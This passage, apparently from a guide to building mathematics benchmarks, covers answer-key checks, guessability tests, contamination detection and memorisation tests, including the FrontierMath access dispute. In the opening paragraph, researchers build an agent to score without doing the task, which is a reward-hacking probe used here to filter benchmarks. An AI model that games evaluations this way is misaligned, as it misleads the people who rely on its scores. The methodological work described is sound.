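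If the model can run code, the files it can access also need checking. For tasks that a model does at a computer terminal, Reflection AI checked that the environment contained no privileged information. It also built an agent that tried to earn full marks without doing the task, and dropped every task on which the agent succeeded. The same test would suit mathematics benchmarks that give models a Python environment.

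### Testing whether the answer can be guessed

A question can give away its answer without stating it if only a few answers are plausible. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) requires that the chance of guessing correctly without doing the mathematical work be below 1%. Reviewers checked each problem against this limit, and most answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects.

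One simple test needs only the list of keys. A script counts how often each key occurs and calculates the score from always giving the most common one. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) did this for the 7,500 training problems of MATH. Always answering "2" scores 2.69%, and the ten most common answers cover 20.6% of the keys. The paper also classes 56% of the keys as "bounded", meaning the answer comes from a limited range, but this includes whole numbers up to 100, which a random guess gets right only 0.5% of the time. By FrontierMath's limit, the clearly guessable keys are mostly the whole numbers from −10 to 10, which make up about a quarter of all keys. A guesser who knew the answer was in that range and always said "2" would be right about 11% of the time.

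A question's wording can also show that it is guessable. Reflection AI removed yes/no and multiple-choice questions, questions that list the candidate answers, and questions whose subject allows few values, such as the rank of a small matrix. It also removed questions that a model can answer by reciting a definition. These filters are for training data, where guessable questions teach a model to guess. In a benchmark, guessable questions mainly help weak models. In *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), which is based on the Putnam competition, almost every model scored higher when two-answer questions were included. The difference was smaller for stronger models, which solved similar shares of two-answer questions and other questions.

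A direct test of whether an answer can be guessed is to ask a model many times for an immediate answer, without reasoning. If the true chance of a correct guess is 1%, the probability of 300 wrong guesses is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 misses are fair evidence that the chance is below 1%, at least for that model's way of guessing. A correct answer is harder to interpret, because a strong model may do some mathematics even in a short reply, or remember the problem.

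Some guesses are visible only in a model's reasoning. The *SKYLENAGE Technical Report* (2025) describes models that reached correct final answers through shortcuts or inconsistent steps, mostly on the hardest problems. In one trigonometry problem, several models stated the correct bound, 3/2, without showing that any example reaches it. A developer who reads a few successful solutions to each hard item can find such shortcuts and change the question.

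### A short pipeline

The following pseudocode combines the cheaper checks. It returns a list of warnings and deletes nothing.

```
check(item, benchmark):
    s = item.statement
    warnings = []

    if s does not compile:                    add "LaTeX"
    if s has web codes or odd symbols:        add "stray text"
    if the solution has a power a^b
       and s has "ab" but not a^b:            add "lost exponent"
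    if s mentions a figure, table, options
       or earlier part that is not there:     add "missing content"
    if s has no question or instruction:      add "no question"
    if s asks for a proof or an estimate,
       or states a scoring rule:              add "answer type"
    if another item has the same text:        add "duplicate"
    if the key is not a readable value:       add "corrupted key"
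    if the key is a whole token in any text
       or file the model receives:            add "answer shown"
    if the key is yes/no or very common:      add "guessable"

    return warnings
```

A person then reviews every flagged item, repairs or removes it, and reruns the check. The line about scoring rules matters because the "almost-square" question asks "how many" and then explains how the contest will award points, without ever using the word "estimate".

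The script would not flag a missing condition, a wrong answer key that looks normal, or the RIMO question that treats 4 as the smallest non-prime number. It would also miss an Omni-MATH item that asks for the smallest positive integer that does not appear in any problem statement at HMMT November 2023, a student competition. The item compiles, asks a clear question and has a single whole-number answer, 22. But nobody can work out the answer without the competition's question sheets, so Ballon and colleagues tagged the item for deletion. GPT-5 answered 22, perhaps by guessing or perhaps because its training data included the competition's problems.

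## Searching for the problem in public text and training data

A clear question with a correct answer key is still a poor test if it appeared in the model's training data. Model developers can search their training data and delete every example that matches a test item. Benchmark curators usually cannot see that data, so they search other benchmarks, open text collections and the web. Both groups use much the same methods and usually start with the ones that take the least work.

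### Exact matches and shared runs of words

The simplest check searches for the whole question, ignoring capitalization, spaces and punctuation. Ma and colleagues started with this check when they built EternalMath, comparing each new problem with sets such as GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam. An exact match almost always means the problem is a duplicate, but changing a single word in the question is enough to prevent a match.

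Most developers therefore look for shared n-grams. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and a text of L words contains L − n + 1 of them. The usual length is 13. OpenAI used it for GPT-3 and later used runs of 50 characters for GPT-4, according to Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. *MiST* (2026), which covers models trained for cybersecurity, describes the procedure:

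1. Cut every benchmark question into 13-grams and store each distinct one in a hash set, a structure that a program can search equally fast whatever its size.
2. Slide a 13-word window along each training example, one word at a time.
3. Flag the example as soon as one window matches an entry in the set.

The same rule is common in mathematics. *MathForm* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to translate mathematics into Lean after removing every training example that shared any 13-gram with a test problem.

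The invented counting problem with the answer 47 shows what the rule catches. The question has 16 words, so it contains four 13-grams.

| Text in the training data | Same problem? | Longest shared run | Does the 13-gram rule remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The identical question | Yes | 16 words | Yes |
| "How many positive integers not exceeding 100 are divisible by 3, by 5 or by both?" | Yes | 10 words | No |
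| "Find the number of positive integers up to 100 that are multiples of 3 or 5." | Yes | 5 words | No |
| "How many positive integers up to 100 are divisible by 3, by 5 or by 7?" | No, the answer is 55 | 15 words | Yes |

The rule also cannot flag a question with fewer than 13 words, such as "What is the sum of the prime factors of 2010?" Mathematical notation causes further misses, because renaming a variable or typing a fraction differently breaks a run of matching words.

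Common phrasing causes the opposite error, a false match. Many AIME problems end with "where m and n are relatively prime positive integers. Find m + n." If the plus sign counts as a word, that ending is 13 words long, so a test for shared 13-word runs would match a problem about dice with one about triangles. Yang and colleagues give an example of two unrelated algebra questions that each ask which of two statements are true and offer the same four options, from "True, True" to "False, True". With their letters, the options form a run of 12 words, which would trigger any test with a window of 12 words or fewer.

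### Filtering out false matches

A longer window gives fewer false matches, as *Tmax* (2026) notes, but misses more reworded copies. Several recent projects instead use a shorter window and add a second test.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) checks for overlap with the benchmark using runs of 8 tokens (words or pieces of words). Its developers indexed the benchmark's runs and gave rare ones more weight when scoring each overlap, so an ending that appears in hundreds of problems adds little to the score. Short items also have to match more closely than long ones.

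*MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on medical models, uses a shared 8-gram only to flag a training example for closer comparison. A program then aligns the two texts token by token and removes the training example if they differ by at most half. This would remove the "not exceeding" version of the counting problem, which differs in only two words, and keep a long AIME problem that shares only its ending with another. But it would also remove the question about 3, 5 and 7, which differs from the original in one word and has a different answer, because no method that counts words can distinguish that word from less important ones.

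Matches usually make up a tiny share of the training text. For *K2-Horizon*, the highest rate was 0.026% of documents, in a set of worked reasoning examples. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), which used the 13-gram rule, reports 208 flagged source documents for the MATH benchmark, or 0.001% of the text. Even a small share can contain a whole benchmark, because a benchmark is tiny compared with a training set. In a collection of 10 million documents, 0.026% is 2,600 documents, enough to hold every question in Humanity's Last Exam. *Beyond Rephrasing* calls its counts upper limits on leakage, since partial overlaps also trigger the rule. They are upper limits only for word-for-word copies, and the paper acknowledges that the check does not rule out paraphrases.

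### Comparing meanings

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine similarity of two vectors a and b,

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. After the exact match, Ma and colleagues computed this value for each EternalMath candidate and every problem in the public benchmarks, and discarded the candidate if any value exceeded 0.85.

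This can catch the "multiples of 3 or 5" version, which shares only five consecutive words with the original. The threshold is hard to choose because setting it too high lets reworded copies through, while setting it too low discards different problems on the same subject. The question about 3, 5 and 7 is again a hard case because its subject is almost identical to the original's.

A threshold also cannot simply be reused in another project. *Optimsyn* (2026) uses 0.85 too, but with a different embedding model, and two models can give the same pair of texts quite different similarities. A curator should therefore collect perhaps a hundred pairs, some reworded and some merely similar, and find the similarity score that best separates the two groups under the chosen model.

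EternalMath's filter checks only whether a problem is a near copy of a public benchmark question. But every EternalMath problem comes from a published theorem, and the source paper may be in a model's training data. Ma and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing papers from the past two years.

### Asking a model whether two problems are the same

In 2023, Yang and colleagues at the research group LMSYS set out to show how much the older checks missed. They had a language model reword the questions in three benchmarks until an n-gram test no longer detected them. One GSM8K problem begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" and asks how much Janet earns from the eggs left after breakfast and baking. The reworded version begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day" and tells the same story with the same numbers, but the longest run of words the two versions share is four.

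They then trained small models on the reworded questions and tested them on the originals. Llama 2 13B's score on GSM8K rose from 28.7% to 95.3%, close to the 100% it reached after training on the originals. Training on a Chinese translation of MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, also raised the same model's score on that test, from 54.8% to 80.9%. The n-gram test misses translated questions, and so does the embedding test unless its embedding model handles several languages.

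These gains are much larger than accidental contamination would produce. For MMLU, the models went through the reworded test 16 times and saw little else during that training, whereas a stray copy in a large training set may appear once. The experiment still shows that a model can benefit from training on a test question that has been reworded.

Their remedy, often called the lm-sys decontaminator, has two steps. For each test question, it finds the k training examples with the most similar embeddings. It then gives GPT-4 each pair and asks whether one text is a rewording of the other. LMSYS's *Catch me if you can!* (2023) explains how to run the tool, which uses a small embedding model for the first step. For a given k, the number of GPT-4 queries depends only on the size of the benchmark. With k = 5, checking the 1,319 problems of GSM8K takes 6,595 queries.

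The tool found overlap that nobody had reported. Between 8% and 18% of HumanEval, a programming test, appeared in two large public training sets. A dataset written by GPT-3.5 also contained reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval's problems, so developers can contaminate their data without copying anything from the web.

Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMathInstruct-2*, applied the method to mathematics. They used a model to write 569,000 new training questions similar to those in MATH and GSM8K. For each one, they found the five closest questions across four test sets and asked Llama-3.1-405B whether each was a paraphrase of the new question. They asked about each pair twice, once in each order, in case the order influenced the model. They removed the new question if any of the ten replies was "yes." This took about 5.7 million model calls and removed 50,000 questions, or 9%.

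Their examples show where the model drew the line.

| Test question | Training question | Model's verdict | Do the answers agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat 6 people at a round table with Fred and Gwen opposite each other | The same with Alice and Bob | Paraphrase | Yes |
| Count the triplets of rational numbers a, b, c that are the roots of x³ + ax² + bx + c = 0 | The same with real numbers | Paraphrase | No, 3 and 4 |
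| Arrange the letters of GAMMAS | Arrange the letters of DETAIL | Different | No, 180 and 720 |

The second verdict is wrong if "paraphrase" means the same problem. Allowing real numbers adds a fourth triplet, in which a is the only real solution of 2a³ + 2a² = 1, about 0.565. In training data, this mistake removes one question out of half a million. A curator who dropped a hard test item for the same reason would lose much more, so a person should read each pair before the curator acts on the verdict.

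Toshniwal and colleagues could check their training data only against the test sets they knew about. Omni-MATH appeared after they had finished training, and a later check found about 1.4% of its questions, or roughly 60, in that data.

### What developers use now

In 2026, developers use both the plain 13-gram rule and combinations of all three methods. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives detailed settings for one combined system. The developers applied this system to the data for the later stages of training, when a model learns to follow instructions and solve tasks.

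| Step | Setting |
|---|---|
| Clean the training text | Keep the question only and delete standard phrases |
| Measure shared wording | The share of the benchmark question's 8-word and 13-word runs that the training text contains |
| Measure shared meaning | Split both texts into overlapping pieces of 512 bytes and take the highest cosine similarity between any two pieces |
| Choose candidates for each benchmark question | The 20 best by combined score, plus the 2 best on each measure |
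| Ask a model | Only if shared meaning is at least 0.75 or shared wording at least 0.5 |
| Remove | If Claude Opus 4.6 labels the pair as contaminating, with a severity of at least 3 |

Deleting standard phrases first removes endings like the AIME one. Splitting the texts matters because one copied problem would hardly affect a single vector for a long page.

The counting problem shows how the two measures complement each other. It contains nine 8-word runs. The "not exceeding" version contains three of them (0.33), so it goes to Claude only if its similarity in meaning scores at least 0.75, which seems likely. The version about 3, 5 and 7 contains eight (0.89), so it goes to Claude on wording alone, and Claude can then determine that the problems differ.

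### Searching the web

A curator without access to the training data can search the web instead, assuming that developers have probably collected whatever is public. *BenchMarker* tested this approach on 229 multiple-choice questions, most of them not mathematical. A person searched for each question on Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Brave, and marked it as contaminated if any page contained it exactly. About 54% of the questions were online. A second person repeated 50 of the searches and agreed on 84% of them, so even a careful search by hand is not fully reliable.

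The researchers then compared automatic checks with these labels. A program sent each question and its answer to a search service, and a language model judged whether the results contained the item exactly or almost exactly. Pages that only covered the same facts did not count. The best combination, Google with GPT-5, agreed with the person's labels 71% of the time. When it reported a match, it was right 86% of the time, but the published figures imply that it found only about 56% of the questions that were online. One reason is that Google's search API returns only some of the results that its public site shows.

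GPT-5 added little to the search itself, since flagging every question for which Google returned any result did slightly better. Its explanations did help the researchers check individual cases. Searching an index of public training text for the exact question did significantly worse than the web check, partly because it misses any question whose wording has changed.

Models do not necessarily do better on questions that are online. In *BenchMarker*'s audit of 12 benchmarks, ten models averaged 85% on the MMLU questions that the tool found online and 75% on the others. But on two small sets of mathematics exam questions, the models scored 2 and 5 percentage points lower on the questions it found online than on the rest.

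### QEDBench's search for solutions

An agent can search more thoroughly than a single query allows, because it can follow links, open documents and try other wordings. Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) used one in *QEDBench* to check 272 advanced undergraduate and beginning graduate proof problems. The problems came from textbooks and university exams, and the researchers had reworded all of them by hand. After searching the web themselves, they gave each problem to o3-deep-research, an OpenAI web-search agent.

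Their instructions to the agent counted a page as a match only if it contained a complete solution to the same problem, or to a rewording that kept every object, parameter and condition. Special cases, more general results and similar problems did not count. For a reworded problem, the agent had to explain how the notation corresponded, for example "their n = our k". It also had to give the page's address and a short piece of evidence. By this definition, the problem about the letters of DETAIL would not match the one about GAMMAS, and the real-number version of the cubic problem would not match the rational one.

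The agent found solutions to 88 problems and found none for 126 others. The researchers left out the remaining 58 as unclear, including all 19 in graph theory.

Five models then wrote proofs, and experts graded them on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Solution found online (88 problems) | No solution found (126 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.826 | 0.809 |
| Proofs scoring at least 0.9 | 70.4% | 69.3% |

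The difference of 0.017 is not statistically significant (p = 0.32). The gap was not significant for any individual model either. It was largest for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, at 0.067, and practically zero for GPT-5 Pro. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the models solve these problems by deduction rather than memorisation.

The data do not support so strong a conclusion. They are compatible with a true advantage of up to about 0.05 for the problems found online, and somewhat more if we account for the same problems appearing five times in the comparison. More importantly, the two groups may hardly differ in what the models had seen. All the problems came from existing textbooks and exams, so the 126 without a match are not new; the agent did not find their solutions. If it missed as large a share of what is online as *BenchMarker*'s tool did, about 70 of the 126 would have solutions on the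 web. The result shows only that whether an agent can find a solution is a poor predictor of how well these models do.

### Why finding nothing does not prove that a problem is new

Most leading developers do not publish their training data, so a curator can search only part of what a model has read. That data may include:

- **Books.** A textbook exercise may exist only in a scanned or paid copy that search engines do not show.
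- **Translations.** A problem in an English benchmark may come from a Russian or Chinese contest, where neither an English search nor most embedding models would find it.
- **Forum posts.** The author may have asked about the problem years ago on a site that has since closed, or posted it as a photograph.
- **Generated text.** A model may have written a close variant for a training set that nobody published.

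The same mathematics can also appear in different words. A search for the wording of the FrontierMath problem that GPT-5.4 Pro solved might not have found the 2011 preprint, because a paper states a theorem rather than a question.

A search also finds only what exists on the day it is run. If someone posts the solution a week later, a model that finishes training the following year can learn it. Developers often acknowledge these limits. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), on a small language model, reports that its filter removed 23 examples but calls this "not a proof of zero contamination".

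A careful record therefore includes the result "no match found", the date, the places searched and the method. Only tests of a model's behaviour can give evidence that that model has seen the problem.

### What to do with a match

A developer loses almost nothing by deleting a matching training example, so it makes sense to delete doubtful cases too. A curator who drops a test item loses a problem that experts may have spent days writing and checking, so the curator should first decide what kind of match the search found.

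| What the search found | Suggested action |
|---|---|
| The same problem with a full solution | Drop it, or change the mathematics and verify the new answer |
| The same problem without a solution | Label it, and rewrite it if models will be able to search the web during the test |
| A theorem that gives the answer directly | Ask the author whether the problem still needs the intended work |
| The same method with other numbers | Keep it, and label it if the benchmark claims to need new ideas |
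| The same standard phrases only | Keep it |

Dropping every problem that has a solution online is the safest choice when replacements are easy to find, but it would have removed almost a third of Gonzalez and colleagues' 272 problems.

Rewriting a leaked problem avoids having to discard it. *Inference-Time Decontamination* proposes automating this by detecting leaked items and rewriting them without changing their difficulty. Changing only the wording gives little protection. Yang and colleagues trained models on reworded questions, and those models did very well on the originals. A model that has memorised the original will probably recognise a reworded version too. The rewriter has to change a number or condition that affects the answer, and the new problem then needs a new answer key and has to go back to an independent solver.

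Labelling items that have a match takes the least work and keeps every item in the benchmark. The curator stores the type of match, the address and the date with the item, and anyone who uses the benchmark can report separate scores for items with and without a match, as Gonzalez and colleagues did. If a model does much better on the items with a match, memorisation is one possible reason, although well-known problems may also be easier.

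## Keeping problems unseen and testing whether a model has seen them

Since a search cannot settle whether a model has seen a problem, benchmark developers also try to keep their problems out of training data by hiding them or by choosing problems newer than the model. They can also test the model for signs that it remembers a problem.

### Private problem sets

The most direct way to keep problems unseen is to publish only a few examples. Epoch AI has released 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems and normally reports scores on the other 326.

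*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) lists the drawbacks of keeping problems private. Outsiders cannot verify a score on problems they cannot see, and the owner can give some companies access and refuse others. Private problems are also expensive, and Humanity's Last Exam needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributions. Errors take longer to find because few people read the problems.

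Testing a model can also leak the problems, since the evaluator usually has to send them to the developer's servers. When mathematicians tried out questions for First Proof, a series of research problems described below, they turned off the option to share data for training. Google still kept the questions for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. For the second round, they used only services that promised to store nothing, which ruled out GPT-5.5 Pro. As a similar precaution, Epoch AI ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company, Fireworks, but the service failed so often that Epoch AI settled for testing it on a random sample of 100 problems.

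*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments. In principle, these allow a model to be tested without the evaluator handing over the problems or the developer handing over the model.

### Who can see FrontierMath

OpenAI paid Epoch AI to produce FrontierMath and owns the first 300 problems. Under the terms described in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI may test any company's models on these problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else. OpenAI received all the problem statements and most of the solutions. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, Epoch AI picked 50 solutions at random to withhold so that it could test models on answers that no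 developer had.

OpenAI later commissioned a harder set of 50 problems, called Tier 4. The original 300 make up Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI listed OpenAI's access to the private problems when it tested GPT-5.4:

| Part | Private problems | Statements OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

These counts are for the first version. For the June 2026 version, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) mentions only "exclusive access to a subset", without giving counts.

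Withholding only the solution is weak protection, because a developer with the statement can pay mathematicians to solve it. Withholding the statement too, as Epoch AI does for 20 Tier 4 problems, is much stronger, but those statements still reach OpenAI's servers during a test. Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4 by entering the problems into the web app, because the model had no API at the time.

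### The 2025 dispute over disclosure

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI's role. Its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose that role, which Epoch AI requested before the launch. OpenAI agreed only shortly before it announced its o3 model that December. It reported that o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath, while earlier models had solved about 2% of the problems. Epoch AI then disclosed OpenAI's funding but not who owned the problems or could see them.

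In January 2025, a forum post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew wide attention to the arrangement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI acknowledged that its contract had not barred it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder, wrote that "we should have pushed harder for the ability to be transparent".

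The dispute was also about whether the access had inflated o3's score. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and OpenAI staff denied using them to guide o3's development. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this at the time because Epoch AI had not finished the held-out set.

A developer that keeps a promise not to train on the problems can still gain an advantage by using benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model, which Balunovic and colleagues count as contamination. Suppose a developer has ten versions that can each solve 25% of problems of this kind, and tests them all on the same 290. Each score has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If the ten scores vary independently, the best will be about 29% on average, 4 points too high, even though none of the problems was in the training data.

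Epoch AI later ran its own test of o3 and got a lower score than OpenAI had. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives several possible reasons, including that OpenAI may have used more computing power or a stronger setup. The two organizations also used different sets of problems, 180 for OpenAI and 290 for Epoch AI.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they take part. It also changed the terms for a later benchmark of unsolved problems. Epoch AI owns that benchmark, and any company can buy access to the programs that check the answers, although only OpenAI has done so.

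### Unpublished research problems

Mathematicians regularly prove small results that they do not publish for months. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) collected ten of these, with proofs of about five pages or less. They published the questions with encrypted solutions in February 2026 and released the information needed to decrypt them on 13 February. Encryption kept the solutions hidden and prevented the authors from quietly changing them after seeing what the models produced.

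Some of the questions were less new than they seemed. One question's author had posted a very short proof sketch on a personal homepage, and a GPT model quoted it as if it were a detailed proof. For another question, a model found a better solution than the author's, and the author then found the main idea of the model's solution in a 2016 paper.

The organisers also could not tell how much human help the entrants had. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), for example, presents attempts by an internal model at all ten questions. For the second batch, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers therefore ran every test themselves and accepted only systems built on publicly available models. Contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with an AI system except through a service that stored nothing, and not to work for AI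 companies for several months.

Before choosing the problems, the organisers had the problem authors test the candidates on several models. The organisers then dropped two candidates because a model had reduced one directly to a published result and an AI search had found a reference that quickly gave the other. Problems closely related to published results were still selected. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof from an earlier paper by the problem's author, and several solutions copied the paper's terminology without citing it.

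The main drawback is the demand on people's time. Thirty specialists graded the 39 solutions in the second batch, and any new system requires another round of grading. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year. Each batch can be used only once because the organisers publish everything afterwards.

The sets are also too small for precise scores. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system solved 9 of 10 problems in the third batch. Its true success rate on such problems could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to nearly 100%. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, so even harder problems may be needed.

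### New competitions and forum posts

Competitions supply new problems every year without any effort from the benchmark's developers. MathArena tests models on each competition soon after it ends. By the time of their 2025 paper, Balunovic and colleagues had tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions, for about $2,000. A model released after a competition may have trained on its problems, so the public leaderboard marks that model's results with a warning.

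A single competition has few questions, so scores on it are imprecise. Balunovic and colleagues ask each question four times and calculate the margin of error as if all the answers were independent. For a model that scores 90% on a 30-question contest, this gives a standard error of 2.7 points. But a model often gets the same question right or wrong every time. If it always did, the repeated attempts would add no information, and the standard error would be 5.5 points. Competitions are also becoming too easy to separate the best models. In 2025, GPT-5 averaged 91% on four of them.

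Internet forums provide far more questions. Mahdavi, Li and colleagues (2025) built LiveAoPSBench from posts on the Art of Problem Solving forum, where people discuss competition problems, and described it in *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*. It has 3,863 questions from 2024, each with the date of its post, so testers can use only questions posted after a model's training data ends.

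In this automatic process, two language models rewrite the solutions that users posted, and a program drops the question if the rewritten answers disagree. Both models start from the same posted solution, so they can easily preserve its errors. Another filter removes questions that share a run of eight words with common training sets. But a new post may contain an old problem, and Mahdavi and colleagues acknowledge that reworded copies can remain.

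### Open problems

A benchmark does not need to be secret if nobody knows the answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a public benchmark of 68 conjectures that Epoch AI released in September 2026. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. He chose the conjectures from 652 that were open in August 2026, requiring that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

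There is no answer key, so the grader has to check proofs. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, and a separate program confirms that the model proved exactly the given statement. The model has one attempt, which ends after 72 hours or $300 of computing. It has no internet access but can consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures in the first run, and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, settled none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra settled three more. All its attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

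Such low scores give little information about the differences between models, and they may understate mathematical ability, since the model must also write its proof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model took 1.2 million lines to write in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof used. The statements can also be wrong. Fifty come from Formal Conjectures, the collection in which Moalla and colleagues found mistranslations, and Epoch AI was seeking further expert review when it released the benchmark.

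By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 open problems, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The published solutions may enter the training data of later models. Epoch AI plans to drop every conjecture solved before a model's training data ends, and to compare all models on the rest.

However, the dropped conjectures will mostly be the easier ones. If Epoch AI dropped all 17, GPT-6 Astra's score would fall from 2 out of 68 to 0 out of 51, because the 17 include the two conjectures it settled. The remaining problems would still be a fair test of a new model, but comparing scores on them would no longer show how much earlier models could do.

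### Comparing old problems with new ones

When a benchmark is already public, researchers look for contamination in a model's behaviour, usually by comparing its scores on two sets of problems that differ only in whether the model could have seen them.

Scale AI wrote GSM1k in 2024 as a new set of problems to match GSM8K. People solved both sets at about the same speed, so a model that had learned grade-school arithmetic should do equally well on both. But some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and several families of models did worse at almost every size. The strongest models showed little or no gap. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that they had memorised some of it.

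A gap can also arise because the new problems are slightly harder, or by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on both sets, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a gap of less than about 3 points could easily be due to chance.

Changing the numbers in existing problems takes less work than writing new ones. If the counting problem asks about integers up to 200 instead of 100, the answer changes from 47 to 93 (66 + 40 − 13). The wrong answers are then more informative than the score, because a model that still answers 47 has probably recalled the old answer, whereas any other wrong answer suggests an ordinary mistake.

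*Putnam-AXIOM* changed the variables and constants in 100 Putnam problems. The score of o1-preview, the strongest model tested, fell by 19.6 points from 41.9%. The models that Luong and colleagues tested on rewritten olympiad problems lost at most 3.5 points. Even if a model has not seen the originals, its score can fall because the rewritten problems are harder or have faulty answer keys. Testing a model trained before the original problems appeared can help, since having seen them cannot explain any fall in its score.

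Epoch AI once ran this kind of test by accident. An error in the statement of a public FrontierMath problem changed the correct answer to 281,718,171,540. Several models gave that number, so on this problem they seem to have worked from the statement rather than from memory of the intended answer.

### Completing a truncated problem

Wu and colleagues tested memorization more directly by giving models the first part of each problem and asking them to continue. The earlier example about 2²⁴ came from this test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen model's rate fell to zero on problems published after its release, so it is unlikely that the model was merely good at guessing how questions end.

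That comparison matters because some endings are predictable. The first ten of the counting problem's 16 words are "How many positive integers up to 100 are divisible by". A model might continue with "3, by 5 or by both?" because 3 and 5 are the usual numbers in such exercises. A match is much stronger evidence that the model has seen the problem when the missing part contains an unusual number or condition, and when the model also gives the right answer despite being shown only part of the question.

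A model's failure to complete the text of a problem is weak evidence that it has not seen the problem. The model may have trained on a translation or a reworded version, or may remember the method and answer but not the exact words. Later training on conversations can also make a model less likely to continue a text, even when it is able to.

### Scores before and after a training date

Dated problems can also reveal memorisation, because a model that memorised some earlier problems should do worse on those posted after its training data ends. Mahdavi and colleagues plotted the accuracy of various models on forum questions over 18 months, and every model's accuracy declined, by between 2.4% and 23.6%. Balunovic and colleagues also found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024, a public competition that many developers use as a test.

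The forum questions may simply have become harder, or their extracted answers less reliable. All the models faced the same questions, so this would have affected all of them, but not necessarily equally. A better test compares models whose training data end at different times, as in this invented example:

| Model | Questions from January to June | Questions from July to December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
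| A, with training data up to June | 60% | 48% | −12 points |
| B, with training data up to December | 60% | 56% | −4 points |

Model B could have seen both sets, so its 4-point drop estimates how much harder the later questions are. The other 8 points of model A's drop are then the benefit of having seen the earlier set. This assumes that harder questions affect both models equally, and that model B gained as much from any exposure to the later questions as to the earlier ones. The second assumption is doubtful because older posts have had more time to spread to other websites.

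### The held-out test on GPT-5.4 Pro

FrontierMath's held-out problems can be used to check whether OpenAI's access to the other problems helped its models. If it did, an OpenAI model should do better on the shared problems than on the held-out ones. Epoch AI published both scores for GPT-5.4 Pro. The counts in brackets are calculated from the percentages.

| Part | Shared with OpenAI | Held out | Shared minus held out |
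|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% (123 of 237) | 42% (22 of 53) | +10 points |
| Tier 4 | 25% (7 of 28) | 55% (11 of 20) | −30 points |

Epoch AI notes that neither difference is statistically significant. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, confirms this for Tier 4. Suppose that access made no difference and that the 18 solved problems were a random selection from the 48. The chance that exactly x of them were held out is

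P(x) = C(20, x) × C(28, 18 − x) / C(48, 18),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For x = 11, this is 0.027. The p-value is the total probability of every result that is no more likely than this one, which here means 4 or fewer held-out problems, or 11 or more. The total is 0.068, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

The gap is also in the opposite direction from the one contamination would cause. A one-sided test for whether the model did unusually well on the shared problems gives p = 0.99.

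This doesn't rule out contamination, because so small a set can detect only a very large effect. With 18 problems solved in total, the model's advantage on the shared problems would have been significant only if it had solved at least 14 of those 28 (50%) and at most 4 of the 20 held-out ones (20%). If the model could solve 38% of Tier 4 problems without memorisation, it would need to have memorised about 20 of the shared problems for the test to have a roughly 80% chance of detecting it. Memorising five would raise its Tier 4 score by about 6 points, and the test would usually miss it.

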